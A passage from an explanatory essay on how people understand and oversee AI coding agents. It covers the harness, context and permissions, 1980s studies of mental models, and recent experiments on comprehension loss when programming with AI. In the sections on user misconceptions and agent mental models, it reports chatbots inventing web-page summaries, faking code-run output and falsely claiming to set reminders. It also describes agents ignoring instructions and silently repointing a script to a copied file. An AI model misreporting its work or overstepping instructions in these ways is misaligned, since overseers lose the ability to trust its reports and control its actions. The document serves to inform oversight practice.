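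Students who named a language model succeeded on 27% of their requests, compared with 22% for the others. The difference is small, and those students may simply have had more experience with such tools.

Teachers can show the randomness in a language model's output without a computer. *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes workshops in which participants build a simple language model by hand. They record which words follow which in a text, then generate new text by weighted random choice. The exercise shows them why the same opening can lead to different sentences. More than 400 people have taken part, and participants report that it demystifies language models, but these self-reports don't measure how well they can predict a model's behavior. The hand-built model is also a drastic simplification, because real models take the whole request into account. *Turning Language Model Training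 from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a more realistic exercise, in which first-year computing students train a small language model and researchers track how the students' explanations change.

A person could understand all of this and still be wrong about what a chatbot can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that could only read and write text. In 450 conversations, the user's request assumed an ability the chatbot didn't have. The most common was reading web pages (221 conversations), followed by calculating (85), running code (84) and producing images or other non-text output (62). A few users expected the chatbot to remember an earlier conversation or to reach their own computer.

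Some of these users may only have been testing the chatbot, and the AI system that screened the conversations may have missed cases. The chatbot's replies are more worrying. A rough word search found an explicit correction in only about a quarter of the web-page conversations and about 36% of the code-running ones. In other cases, the chatbot made up a page's contents or presented invented output as the result of running the code, and it told one user that it had set a reminder.

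Among users who asked it to read a web page, 18% did so in more than one conversation, but nobody repeated a request for an image. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users notice when a picture is missing but can mistake an invented summary for a real one (though people who didn't get their picture may just have left).

Many of today's agents read web pages, run code and change files. Someone who learned in 2023 that a chatbot can't run code has a mental model that was accurate then but is now outdated. A system's abilities depend heavily on the software around the language model, which neither a dictionary nor a table of word counts represents.

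### A notional machine for an agent

The closest thing to a notional machine for agents is in UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, which divide an agent's step among three layers. The language model chooses what to do next. The harness, the program around the model, checks the request against its rules and passes it on. The operating system or an outside service then carries it out. Claude Code, for example, is a harness, and Claude Fable 5 is a model that can run in it. The slides cite a test in which a better harness raised the same model's score on terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5.

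Suppose Maya asks an agent to repair her simulation. The harness sends her request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model outputs text that calls the test tool. The harness runs the tests and adds the result, such as "2 failed, 14 passed", to the model's next input. This repeats until the model outputs an answer without calling a tool. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding*, a lecture from another course, describes the same loop and notes that a programmer can write its core in 200 lines.

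The slides list "the model executes a tool directly" among common misunderstandings and explain that nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool. Maya can learn from this that "I ran the tests and they pass" is only text from the model, and that the harness's record of the command and its output is much better evidence.

The loop also explains the model's context, which is the information it has to work with. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the agent's software rebuilds the context for every call, resending the instructions, tool descriptions and entire history, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Maya sees only part of this context. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, mentions the "invisible prompts" that a harness adds. When a conversation gets too long for the context, MIT CSAIL explains, the agent has a model summarise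 the earlier part and replaces the original with the summary. If Maya said at the start to leave the turbines folder alone, and the summary omits this, the model no longer has that instruction.

Other information outlasts the conversation. Many agents load a file of standing instructions, often named AGENTS.md, at the start of each session, and UT Austin warns that outdated instructions mislead every future session. *Memorix* (2026) adds that agents leave behind copies of files, code changes and tool output, which later sessions often reread.

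Users struggle to picture the information a system stores. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants said they had no clear idea how a chatbot's memory works, whatever their technical background. One was unsure whether the chatbot had a memory at all.

Permissions are another hidden part. One request can start many processes. In UT Austin's example, a two-line prompt leads to six commands. The harness may require approval before running some of them. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, can limit which files the commands can read or change and which network addresses they can reach. An explanation of permissions would therefore distinguish what Maya asked for from what the agent can do.

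The language model's randomness also affects what the agent does. MIT CSAIL recommends running several copies of an agent on one task and keeping the best result. Because of the same randomness, an agent that tidied a folder safely on Monday might choose different commands for the same request on Tuesday.

MIT CSAIL also offers a simpler picture, a manager with an intern who does the detailed work and sometimes needs correcting. The comparison helps in deciding how closely to check the work but, like the box and the parking space, it is wrong for some questions. It would mislead Maya about memory, because an intern remembers yesterday's correction, while an agent in a new session has it only if somebody, or the agent itself, stored it where the harness will load it. Both courses offer these pictures as teaching aids, without evidence that students who learn them predict an agent's behaviour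 any better.

Most people who already work with agents feel that they understand them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what agents do, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. The interviews help explain the mismatch. People felt sure about what they could see, such as output and changed files, but much less sure about how an agent decides, when it asks for permission, or what its sub-agents (helper agents it starts for parts of a task) are doing.

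The doubts may be a good sign, since a person who knows that a model's report is only text has reason to check it. But respondents rated their own understanding and weren't asked to predict what an agent would do, so the survey can't distinguish people who doubt because they understand the agent's loop from people who are just uneasy.

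## Does knowing how a system works help people catch its failures?

Even a survey that tested what those practitioners knew about agents would not have shown whether people who know more catch more mistakes. Psychologists and engineers studied this question in the early 1980s through experiments in which people operated control panels, calculators and simulated factories, but the results seem to conflict.

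Intuitively, people who understand a machine should run it better, but almost anyone can make an overseas phone call without knowing how the telephone network works. Kieras and Bovair (1983) started from this puzzle in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* and built a device to test whether such knowledge helps.

### A control panel for a starship

The device was a panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two firing buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people, the rote group, learned only which controls to operate and in what order. Another twenty, the model group, first studied a text and a diagram that presented the panel as the weapons control of the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*, and they had to pass a quiz before going on.

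In the diagram, power flows from the ship into an energy booster and then into a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The selector determines which accumulator can feed the phaser bank, the weapon. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on when the part is working and receiving power, but the secondary accumulator has none. The text did not explain how any of these parts worked inside.

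Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. For example, if the main accumulator failed, they were to fire from the secondary one. If the booster failed, nothing would help, so they were to report the fault and switch off. The researchers took the diagram away before testing everyone, twice that day and once about a week later.

| Measure | Model group | Rote group |
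| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Took a shortcut where one existed, after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Correct after a week when only the phaser bank had failed | 11% | 21% |

The model group learned faster and remembered more. However, its members spent an average of 1,141 seconds studying the model and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so someone who needed only these procedures would have finished sooner without the model.

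The shortcuts are better evidence that the model changed how people worked. Some taught procedures included pointless steps, such as pressing the firing button when the booster's light was already off. The model group skipped these steps three times as often after a week, presumably because they knew what the light meant.

In the last row of the table, the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers don't fire. The light means the main accumulator is working, so the phaser bank must be broken and trying the secondary accumulator won't help. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. Kieras and Bovair think these people had reduced the malfunction procedures to the single rule of always trying the other accumulator before giving up.

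The percentages in that row come to two people out of 18 and four out of 19, so they don't show that the model made things worse. The mistake was also harmless, an unnecessary step that the scoring counted as an error. Still, hardly anyone in the model group used the diagram that gave the answer, even though they had passed a quiz on it. The model group also sometimes gave up on the device before trying a firing button they should have pressed, which accounted for 28% of their errors but only 5% of the rote group's.

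In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the model tried an average of 9.2 actions per malfunction on their first run, compared with 23.1 for the other five. Those without the model worked through the switches from left to right and invented theories such as "Second in a row won't work". Some suspected the experimenters of tricking them.

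By their third run, the people without the model needed only 8.2 actions, about the same as the 8.4 the model group needed on its second. The experiment was very small, and this time the diagram stayed on display. Still, it makes sense that the model helped most the first time something went wrong, and that practice later made up for not having it. An overseer whose agent has just deleted a folder may not get three attempts to fix the problem.

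### Theory and usable knowledge

The *Star Trek* text contained several kinds of information, any of which might have helped. Kieras (1984) separated their effects in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, using 30 new participants who again had to work out how to operate the panel.

One group of ten got the starship story and a full layout showing which control sat on which power path. Another ten got the same layout without the story, with the phaser bank renamed a "pulser" and the accumulators renamed "activators". Five people got the story and the theory but no layout. They read about matter and antimatter, dilithium crystals and the "energon rings" that store the energy, then passed a quiz on the material. The last five learned nothing about how the device worked inside.

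Both groups that knew the layout needed an average of 6.3 actions per situation. The group with the theory needed 17.7, and the group with neither needed 24.3. With only five people in each of the last two groups, the difference between them could easily be chance, but the study could just as easily have missed a moderate benefit from the theory. The benefit of knowing the layout was far larger and statistically reliable.

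Kieras concludes that people need to know what connects to what, and that power flows along the connections. With that knowledge they can work out what to do next, whereas learning why an energon ring collapses doesn't tell them which button to press. But the theory in this experiment was fictional, and its text deliberately left out the controls. Real theory sometimes has consequences for what an operator should do, so the experiment is a warning only against teaching theory without those consequences.

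*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on what software users know, describes a similar result with calculators. Halasz and Moran taught two groups of students step-by-step sequences for standard calculations. They also explained the calculator's hidden parts to one group, including the stack, where it keeps numbers waiting for the next operation. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, but the group that got the explanation did better on new ones.

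The same review's conclusions about teaching mental models in general are much more tentative. In an experiment by Schlager and Ogden, students learned to write database queries from either a model or a set of methods. Both sped up learning for queries that fitted what the students had been taught. Both groups had trouble with other queries, so a model can evidently be as narrow as a set of methods.

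Another experiment found no benefit from teaching principles where one would most expect it. *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) used PLANT, a simulated production process that participants had to keep running while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. Everyone got minimal instructions. One group also learned procedures, another learned principles (how the parts of the process affect one another over time), and a third learned both.

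A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but they produced equally well, and no group was better at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. However, the people who had learned procedures kept the process steadier.

Morris (1983), *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, is a doctoral thesis that apparently covers the same experiment. It reports that the group with both kinds of instruction also learned how the principles and procedures were related, but did no better on unfamiliar failures. This makes it less likely that participants only needed someone to connect the principles to the job. Morris still recommends helping operators use the knowledge they have, and training them on a real or simulated process as well as in words. The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not show that it works.

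Two things could explain why the PLANT result differs from the starship panel result. If the minimal instructions already explained what was connected to what, all four groups had the knowledge that mattered most in Kieras's experiment, and the principles were an extra, like the energon rings. The PLANT participants also had to keep production going while they thought, whereas people using the starship panel could stop to think. The PLANT result doesn't show which explanation is right, if either is.

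### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, offered a way to think about such results in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). The paper distinguishes three levels of behaviour, and the same person moves between them.

- **Skill-based behaviour** runs smoothly without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. People usually can't explain how they do it.
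- **Rule-based behaviour** follows a stored rule for a familiar situation, such as a recipe, an instruction from a colleague or something that worked last time. People can usually state the rule.
- **Knowledge-based behaviour** begins when no rule fits. A person has to set a goal, think of possible plans and predict their effects, either by trying them out or by running them through a mental model.

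The last name is a little confusing, since a rule is knowledge too. "Knowledge-based" here means reasoning about how the system works.

This explains why the model helped only on new problems in Halasz and Moran's study. The standard problems needed only rules, which both groups had. It also explains the starship panel results, where the model helped somewhat when the experimenters taught everyone the procedures, and a lot when participants had to find them. The difference disappeared once the people without the model had made their own rules.

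It also explains how someone can have a model and not use it. With the broken phaser bank, people had a rule that seemed to fit, so they had no reason to consider what the lights meant. The same could have happened in PLANT. Rasmussen argues that reasoning from a model is hard because a person can hold only a few parts of the problem in mind at once. People therefore prefer chains of simple steps, he says, and seldom go back to explore another line of thought.

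However, this explanation fits either result a little too easily. If a model helps, the person is assumed to have been reasoning, and if it doesn't, they are assumed to have been following a rule. None of these experiments tested a prediction, recorded in advance, of which level people would use. Rasmussen's levels are a good way to organise the findings, but the findings are only weak evidence for the levels.

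### One flowmeter, two routes

Rasmussen's example is a meter that measures flow through a pipe with a valve. Suppose the valve is closed but the meter shows a small flow.

An operator working by rule recalibrates the meter if the valve is closed and the needle isn't at its usual resting point. This takes a minute and doesn't require knowing what is happening in the pipe. It is the right response whenever the meter has drifted, which is presumably why the rule exists.

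Now suppose the meter still shows a flow after recalibration. The rule includes no further steps, so the operator has to treat the reading as information about the pipe. A working meter is registering a flow, so something must be moving even though the valve is supposed to stop it. There could be a leak. The operator can then predict what else a leak would do, such as lower the level in an upstream tank, and check whether that has happened.

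Rasmussen calls the same needle position a sign when it triggers a rule and a symbol when the operator reasons from it. Relying on the rule for too long is dangerous, because an operator who "recalibrated" by turning the needle back to its resting point would hide the leak and believe the problem was solved.

Operators made a mistake of this kind in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They took a gauge's high water reading to mean that the system held too much water, when the reactor was losing coolant through a valve that had stuck open. One operator, Frederick, later told Congress that he had interpreted the gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the designers had expected. Another, Faust, described how they kept trying to work out which procedure applied, although no procedure covered what was happening.

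### Which of an agent's failures would a checklist catch?

A checklist is a set of rules, so it works for failures that somebody has already seen, and an overseer can follow it without knowing why each step matters. A checklist for a coding agent might include looking for the test command and its output in the harness's record, which would catch a model that reported tests it never ran. It might also include searching the commands for deletions outside the chosen folder and restoring a few files from the backup.

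Some checks even catch failures that nobody foresaw. Restoring a sample of files will reveal a bad backup whether the cause is an evicted file, a full disk or something new, because the check tests the result. This supports the view that people can do without understanding the lower layers. But the check only detects the failure, and somebody still has to find out why the file is missing. Rules about mechanisms also go out of date. For example, the rule about skipping file names that begin with a full stop became outdated when macOS changed.

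Suppose Maya's agent has repaired her turbine simulation. The record shows that the tests ran and passed, and nothing on her checklist looks wrong. She then changes the blade angle in blade.csv and reruns the simulation, and the thrust is exactly the same.

No item on the list covers this, so Maya has to reason. The thrust comes from a script, which reads the angle from whatever file its path points to, and that may not be the file she edited. She checks the path and finds that the agent copied blade.csv into a new data folder and pointed the script at the copy, so her own file no longer affects anything.

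To find the fault, Maya needed to know that programs find files by path, and that an agent can both copy files and edit the script that reads them. This is the kind of knowledge that helped on the starship panel. Knowing how a language model learns from text could help with other questions, such as why the same request gives different results on different days, but she did not need it for this fault, just as people using the panel did not need to know about the energon rings.

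Maya also needed to know that blade angle affects thrust, or she would not have suspected a problem. Rasmussen points out that an event is a fault only in relation to what the system is supposed to do. People explain why a system works properly by starting from its purpose, and why it has failed by starting from its parts. Detecting a failure therefore depends heavily on knowing the job, which in Maya's case is engineering, and diagnosing it depends heavily on knowing the machinery, so an overseer can be good at one and very bad at the other.

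Even people who know both may struggle if they can't get the evidence they need. *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1990) studied expert maintenance staff in computer-controlled factories, who had trouble collecting background information and testing their hypotheses. The proposed remedies included changes to plant management and to the control software. Maya's reasoning would have failed if the tool had hidden the script. Better displays might have shown her the new path immediately.

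### How far do the results carry over?

Participants in the starship experiments didn't have to notice failures themselves, because the light either flashed or it didn't. The PLANT experiment likewise measured how well people diagnosed failures. These studies are about diagnosis and intervention, so they offer little evidence on whether knowing a system helps people spot output that looks fine but is wrong, which is often the harder problem with an AI agent. Kieras and Bovair also retested people after only a week or so, whereas a pilot or doctor might lose a skill over years.

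The devices were also simple. Kieras and Bovair warn that the model of a very complex system may take so much learning that it gives no advantage, and that someone who learns a model wrongly may do worse than someone without one. Learning the starship panel's model already took more time than it saved in training, and that model never changed. People who learn how an agent works may have to relearn parts of it after an update.

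Some of this may carry over to language models, even though nobody can fully explain one. Much of what surrounds the model is ordinary software, including the harness, the files, the permissions and the record of commands, and people can draw a diagram of how these are connected. The participants who did well on the starship panel could tell whether an accumulator had failed because they knew where it sat and what depended on it, without knowing how it worked.

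An overseer can treat the language model in the same way. If an agent ignores an instruction to leave a folder alone, the overseer can check whether the instruction was still in the model's context. If a summary dropped it, the fault lies in the software around the model, and adding the instruction to the standing file may fix it. If the instruction was there and the model acted against it, the overseer may never learn why, but can still take away the agent's permission to change that folder.

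This method is less reliable with a language model than with an accumulator. Each part of the starship panel either worked or failed completely, and did so every time, so a single test could rule it out. A language model may follow an instruction nine times and ignore it the tenth. People without a diagram of the panel thought it behaved randomly when it didn't. An overseer of an agent can make the opposite mistake by rewording a request, seeing it succeed, and crediting the new wording for a success that was due to chance.

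## Do people understand less of what they build with AI?

Programmers used to get a mental model of a program mostly by writing it. Anyone who wrote the script for Maya's turbine simulation by hand would know which file it reads, because they would have had to type the path. When an agent writes the script, nobody has to know. Maya can find out by reading the script or asking the agent, but she can also just run it and look at the thrust.

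Several research groups have recently tested whether people who program with AI understand less of what they build. In most experiments, people do a programming task with or without AI, then answer questions about it or do another task on their own.

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how well developers learn a library, a collection of ready-made code that programs can use. According to Anthropic, which published the experiment, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. They used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once.

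Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant in a side panel, which could see their code and would write a correct solution on request. The other group had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67% (about 65% in the summary's chart). A gap that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing queries to the assistant.

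The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is worrying for oversight because debugging means finding out what is wrong with code and why. Anthropic suspects that people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. That is a sensible guess, but the experiment can't confirm it because the researchers didn't control how many errors people ran into. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had little commercial reason to want the overall result.

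The quiz covered Trio's concepts. Someone could do badly on it and still understand the program they had just built, so other researchers asked about that directly.

### Questions about people's own code

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers) each do two programming tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. Participants had up to 75 minutes per task. One task was to write a program from scratch, and the other was to change an existing one. The professionals, for example, wrote an application for keeping gift lists and added features such as a score to the game Snake. About half of the participants used AI on their first task and the rest on their second, so practice or tiredness can't easily explain the results.

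Everyone's program was different, so the researchers had o1, an OpenAI model, write technical questions about each one. Median task completion was more than twice as high with AI. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% for code written with AI and 100% for code written without it.

A median of 100% means that at least half the participants answered every question about their hand-written code correctly. The questions were probably too easy to show how well those people understood their code, so the real gap may be larger. It may also be smaller, because people who finished more of the task had to answer questions about a bigger program.

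In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent by asking 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half of the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets a few lines long, so they had to write the game themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The experiment compares two kinds of AI help, since no students worked without AI.

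Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, which nobody had told them to expect.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed in a certain way? | 74% | 75% |

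The second row shows the most striking gap. The students with the agent could barely recognise their own programs, scoring close to the 50% that guessing between two snippets would give. But the two snippets did exactly the same thing, so a student might understand the game well and still not remember which version was in the file.

The questions in the last row come closest to testing a mental model, because they required a prediction, and the two groups did equally well on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how the website behaves. The second explanation would be reassuring, because correct predictions are more useful to an overseer than the exact wording of the code. The gap in the third row is harder to dismiss, because the students could see the code and those with the agent were still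 much worse at saying what it was for.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their games, such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot. The groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues think that the students who had used the agent started with more complete code but understood it less, and that these two effects cancelled out. Their statistical model fits this explanation, though it relies on correlations between the students' scores. The students who had used the agent needed a better starting point to do equally well, although a manager could fairly say that the agent did no harm if people can extend the code just as well afterwards.

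### Hunting for planted errors

An overseer usually has to notice that something is wrong without being prompted. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study used fault injection, which means planting known errors in a system or its output to see whether people or checks find them.

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each had three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote one program by hand, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers tested the finished programs and sent people back to fix any that failed, so all the final programs passed.

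An experimenter then planted four errors in each person's two programs and five in a program for the third task, which the person had never seen. An error might be a plus swapped for a minus, a reversed condition or a number too large by one. The altered programs still compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid code. Participants had to find the errors by reading, without tools. Until then, they hadn't known the study was about understanding.

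| | Wrote it by hand | Generated it with AI | Never saw it before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per error, plain average | 37 seconds | 60 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Time per error, from the statistical model | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Share of marked places that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The two rows of times differ because a few people took over five minutes per error, which raises the plain averages. The statistical model reduces the influence of these extreme cases and also accounts for the task, the order and people's experience. People were still faster with their own code than with generated code, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). They found 124 of 140 errors in hand-written code and 112 of 140 in generated code. That difference matters to anyone responsible for catching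 errors, but it is only 12 errors across 35 people.

Oertel and colleagues call this loss cognitive debt, the gap between what people understand of a software system and what they need to understand to work on it. In this experiment the debt slowed people down very little. Generating a program took about 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with nearly 25 minutes to write one by hand, and looking for the errors afterwards took only half a minute longer. However, people who generated their code missed more errors. The time they saved doesn't make up for that, and they didn't spend it on extra checking. Ten participants admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the second task as a problem for their "future self".

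Real oversight would probably be harder, because these participants knew there were errors to find, and someone reviewing an agent's work usually doesn't know that.

The experiment may also make hand-written code look safer than it is. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering what used to be there, compared with 34% in generated code. Memory helps when someone has altered a program that used to be right, but not when the program was wrong from the start, because the person remembers the error as part of the code. An agent's mistakes are often there from the start. To find them, an overseer has to compare the code with what it should do, and the experiment doesn't separate that skill from memory.

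### Forgotten, or never learned?

If people know less about AI-assisted work some days later, they may have forgotten it faster, or they may never have taken it in. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tried to tell these explanations apart by giving the same quiz twice.

One study analysed data from 55 undergraduates, mostly beginners, who had half an hour for three short tasks in the programming language C. One group used ChatGPT, and the other could search the web with Google's AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the search group 69%. The students then answered ten questions about the work without access to their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

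The whole gap was there by the end of the session, and Bergh and colleagues found no significant difference in how fast the groups forgot. The ChatGPT group had mostly never learned the material, which is a different problem from skill decay. But two days is a short time, and taking the first quiz may have helped both groups remember the answers.

The results were slightly different for one question, which asked students to recall a line of their own code. In the search group, one student out of 26 couldn't recall any part of a line on either occasion. In the ChatGPT group, the number who couldn't rose from 7 to 12 out of 29. That could mean the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but it is one question and the researchers didn't test the difference.

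The ChatGPT group also spent only about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 in the search group, and may have learned less simply for that reason. Bergh and colleagues deliberately didn't adjust for time, since saving it is part of what the tool does. That is the right choice for measuring the effect of ChatGPT as people normally use it, but it leaves open whether students would have caught up if they had used the saved eight minutes to read the code.

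Bergh and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which AI help improved the coding performance of people learning Python but had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

### Experiments that found no clear difference

Two other experiments used larger programs, and neither found that AI users understood significantly less. In the first (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*), 21 students worked on an online shop with nearly 250 files. They had to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven students could use ChatGPT, and the other ten had only ordinary web search and documentation.

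The students then sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered multiple-choice questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with ChatGPT averaged 0.59 and those without it 0.62. In a second task, the students had to add a login feature without any outside help. Only one student from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group finished it.

This result leaves open whether AI made a difference, because the groups were tiny and the scores within them varied a lot. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a plausible range from about 25 points worse with AI to about 20 points better. That range includes both the 17-point gap that Shen and Tamkin found and no gap at all.

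In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a sports application of about 3,800 lines, with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, their programs passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and they finished the first part in half the time. They answered 48% of the questions about the application correctly after working with Copilot and 52% after working without it. Eight students scored lower on the questions with Copilot and seven scored higher, so the difference could easily be chance.

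Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application a little by the time they used Copilot. That should have raised their scores, though they may also have been tired. Qiao and colleagues have good grounds for saying that finishing a task with AI is poor evidence of understanding it, but their data don't show that Copilot reduced understanding.

In all seven of these experiments, the people with more AI help scored lower on average, by between 3 and about 17 points. That agreement makes the results from small samples less likely to be pure chance, but the tests measure different things, and researchers may be less keen to publish an experiment that found no difference.

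A separate question is whether code written with AI is harder for other people to maintain. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out an experiment on this in advance. Some developers would build a program with or without AI, and new developers would then add to it without AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports the results from 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. The new developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original program was built with AI.

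This is the largest experiment of the group and has the most professionals, so it is good evidence that AI-assisted code isn't generally harder to work with, at least in small programs. But the people it tested had no part in writing the code, so they had to learn it from scratch whether or not AI had helped write it. The result is consistent with the others if using AI affects what the builder learns more than it affects the code.

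### How people used the AI

The averages hide large differences between people who used AI in different ways. Anthropic's summary groups 24 of the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment by six patterns of AI use.

| What they did | People | Time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
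| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who kept handing their errors to the AI scored lowest and were also the slowest.

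The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, but those with AI chose how to use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on how AI affects practice, points out that the experiment therefore shows the average effect of AI, while the comparison between patterns of use is only descriptive. That comparison doesn't show that people can use AI without losing anything as long as they ask good questions, because better developers may be more likely to ask about concepts. Some of the groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people.

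Other experiments found similar links. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the eight students who understood the application best went back from writing code to looking at it about 11 times on average, compared with twice for the other seven. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on questions about their code, while those who let changes through by sending the next request scored 62%. But the first group had also done better on a programming test before the experiment, so they might have scored higher anyway.

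Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer to find errors when more of their final program came straight from the AI, or when they had copied more of the task description into their requests. People who rated themselves as more experienced with AI coding tools also took longer.

The evidence on asking for explanations is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for them tended to score high. But the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain the code averaged only 64%, slightly below even those who pasted in the task description, perhaps because they asked when they were lost. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the students who understood less spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the others, so students may learn less from reading about code than from working on it.

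Alakmeh and colleagues divide their participants into three types. Three "self-sufficient" developers could do everything themselves, ten "understanding-gated" developers worked out a plan but struggled to carry it out without AI, and eight "AI-steered" developers let the AI direct their work. The first two types scored 0.73 and 0.76 on comprehension, and the third scored 0.36. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT for the first task finished it, but none of the eight finished the second task without ChatGPT.

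The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used the comprehension results, including the sketches, to sort students into types. A student who drew a poor sketch was more likely to be classed as AI-steered, so the AI-steered students were bound to have lower scores. Three of the students classed as AI-steered didn't have AI in the experiment. The types may still describe real people, but they can't show that relying on AI caused the poor understanding.

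Researchers could find that out only by assigning the habits, for example by making some people explain the generated code before they can continue.

### How far the results reach

Most of these tests came within minutes of the work, and the longest delay was two days. Many participants were students. The experiments with the clearest gaps used programs small enough for one person to keep in mind, and someone who writes 100 lines by hand can hardly avoid knowing them.

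Even without AI, Qiao and colleagues' students answered only about half of the questions about the sports application, a large system. AI may have made little difference there because nobody learns a system of that size in half an hour, so there was less understanding to lose. But those two experiments also had the fewest participants, so the lack of a clear gap may have nothing to do with the size of the program.

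The AI models were well behind today's best. Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, on their own computers. In their trials, it failed the grading task on the first attempt all ten times when given only the description. Participants who hit this failure had to look into the code or at least try again. With a better model, they might have accepted the first answer and learned less. Oertel and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that a better model would write code that is easier to follow because it is closer to what people expect.

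People seem to have some sense of how well they understand their code. In the experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding higher also tended to do better on the tests. This is more encouraging than the survey in which practitioners said they understood agents, because nobody had tested them. But knowing that their understanding is weak doesn't necessarily lead people to change anything. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

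Many reviewers check work by colleagues or by other people's agents, so the relevant comparison for them is with code they have never seen before, rather than code they wrote by hand. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found 80% of the errors in code they had generated but only 67% in unseen code, and they were about twice as fast with the generated code. Writing requests, trying out the answers and fitting them together evidently taught them something about the code.

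Someone who hands a whole job to an agent may not get even that. The participants who faced unseen code had read a description of what it was supposed to do, then had to find the errors in a program they had not helped write. A person is in much the same position when they write a request, see a message that the work is done, and open the code only when something goes wrong.

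## Do experts and teams lose understanding they once had?

Most people in those experiments were working on something new to them. An engineer who wrote and repaired code by hand for ten years before getting an agent already has a mental model for judging the agent's work. Skill decay could erode that model once the agent does the writing. Few studies record what the same people could do earlier, so the case for decay relies heavily on an argument from 1983 and on research with pilots and doctors.

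### The ironies of automation

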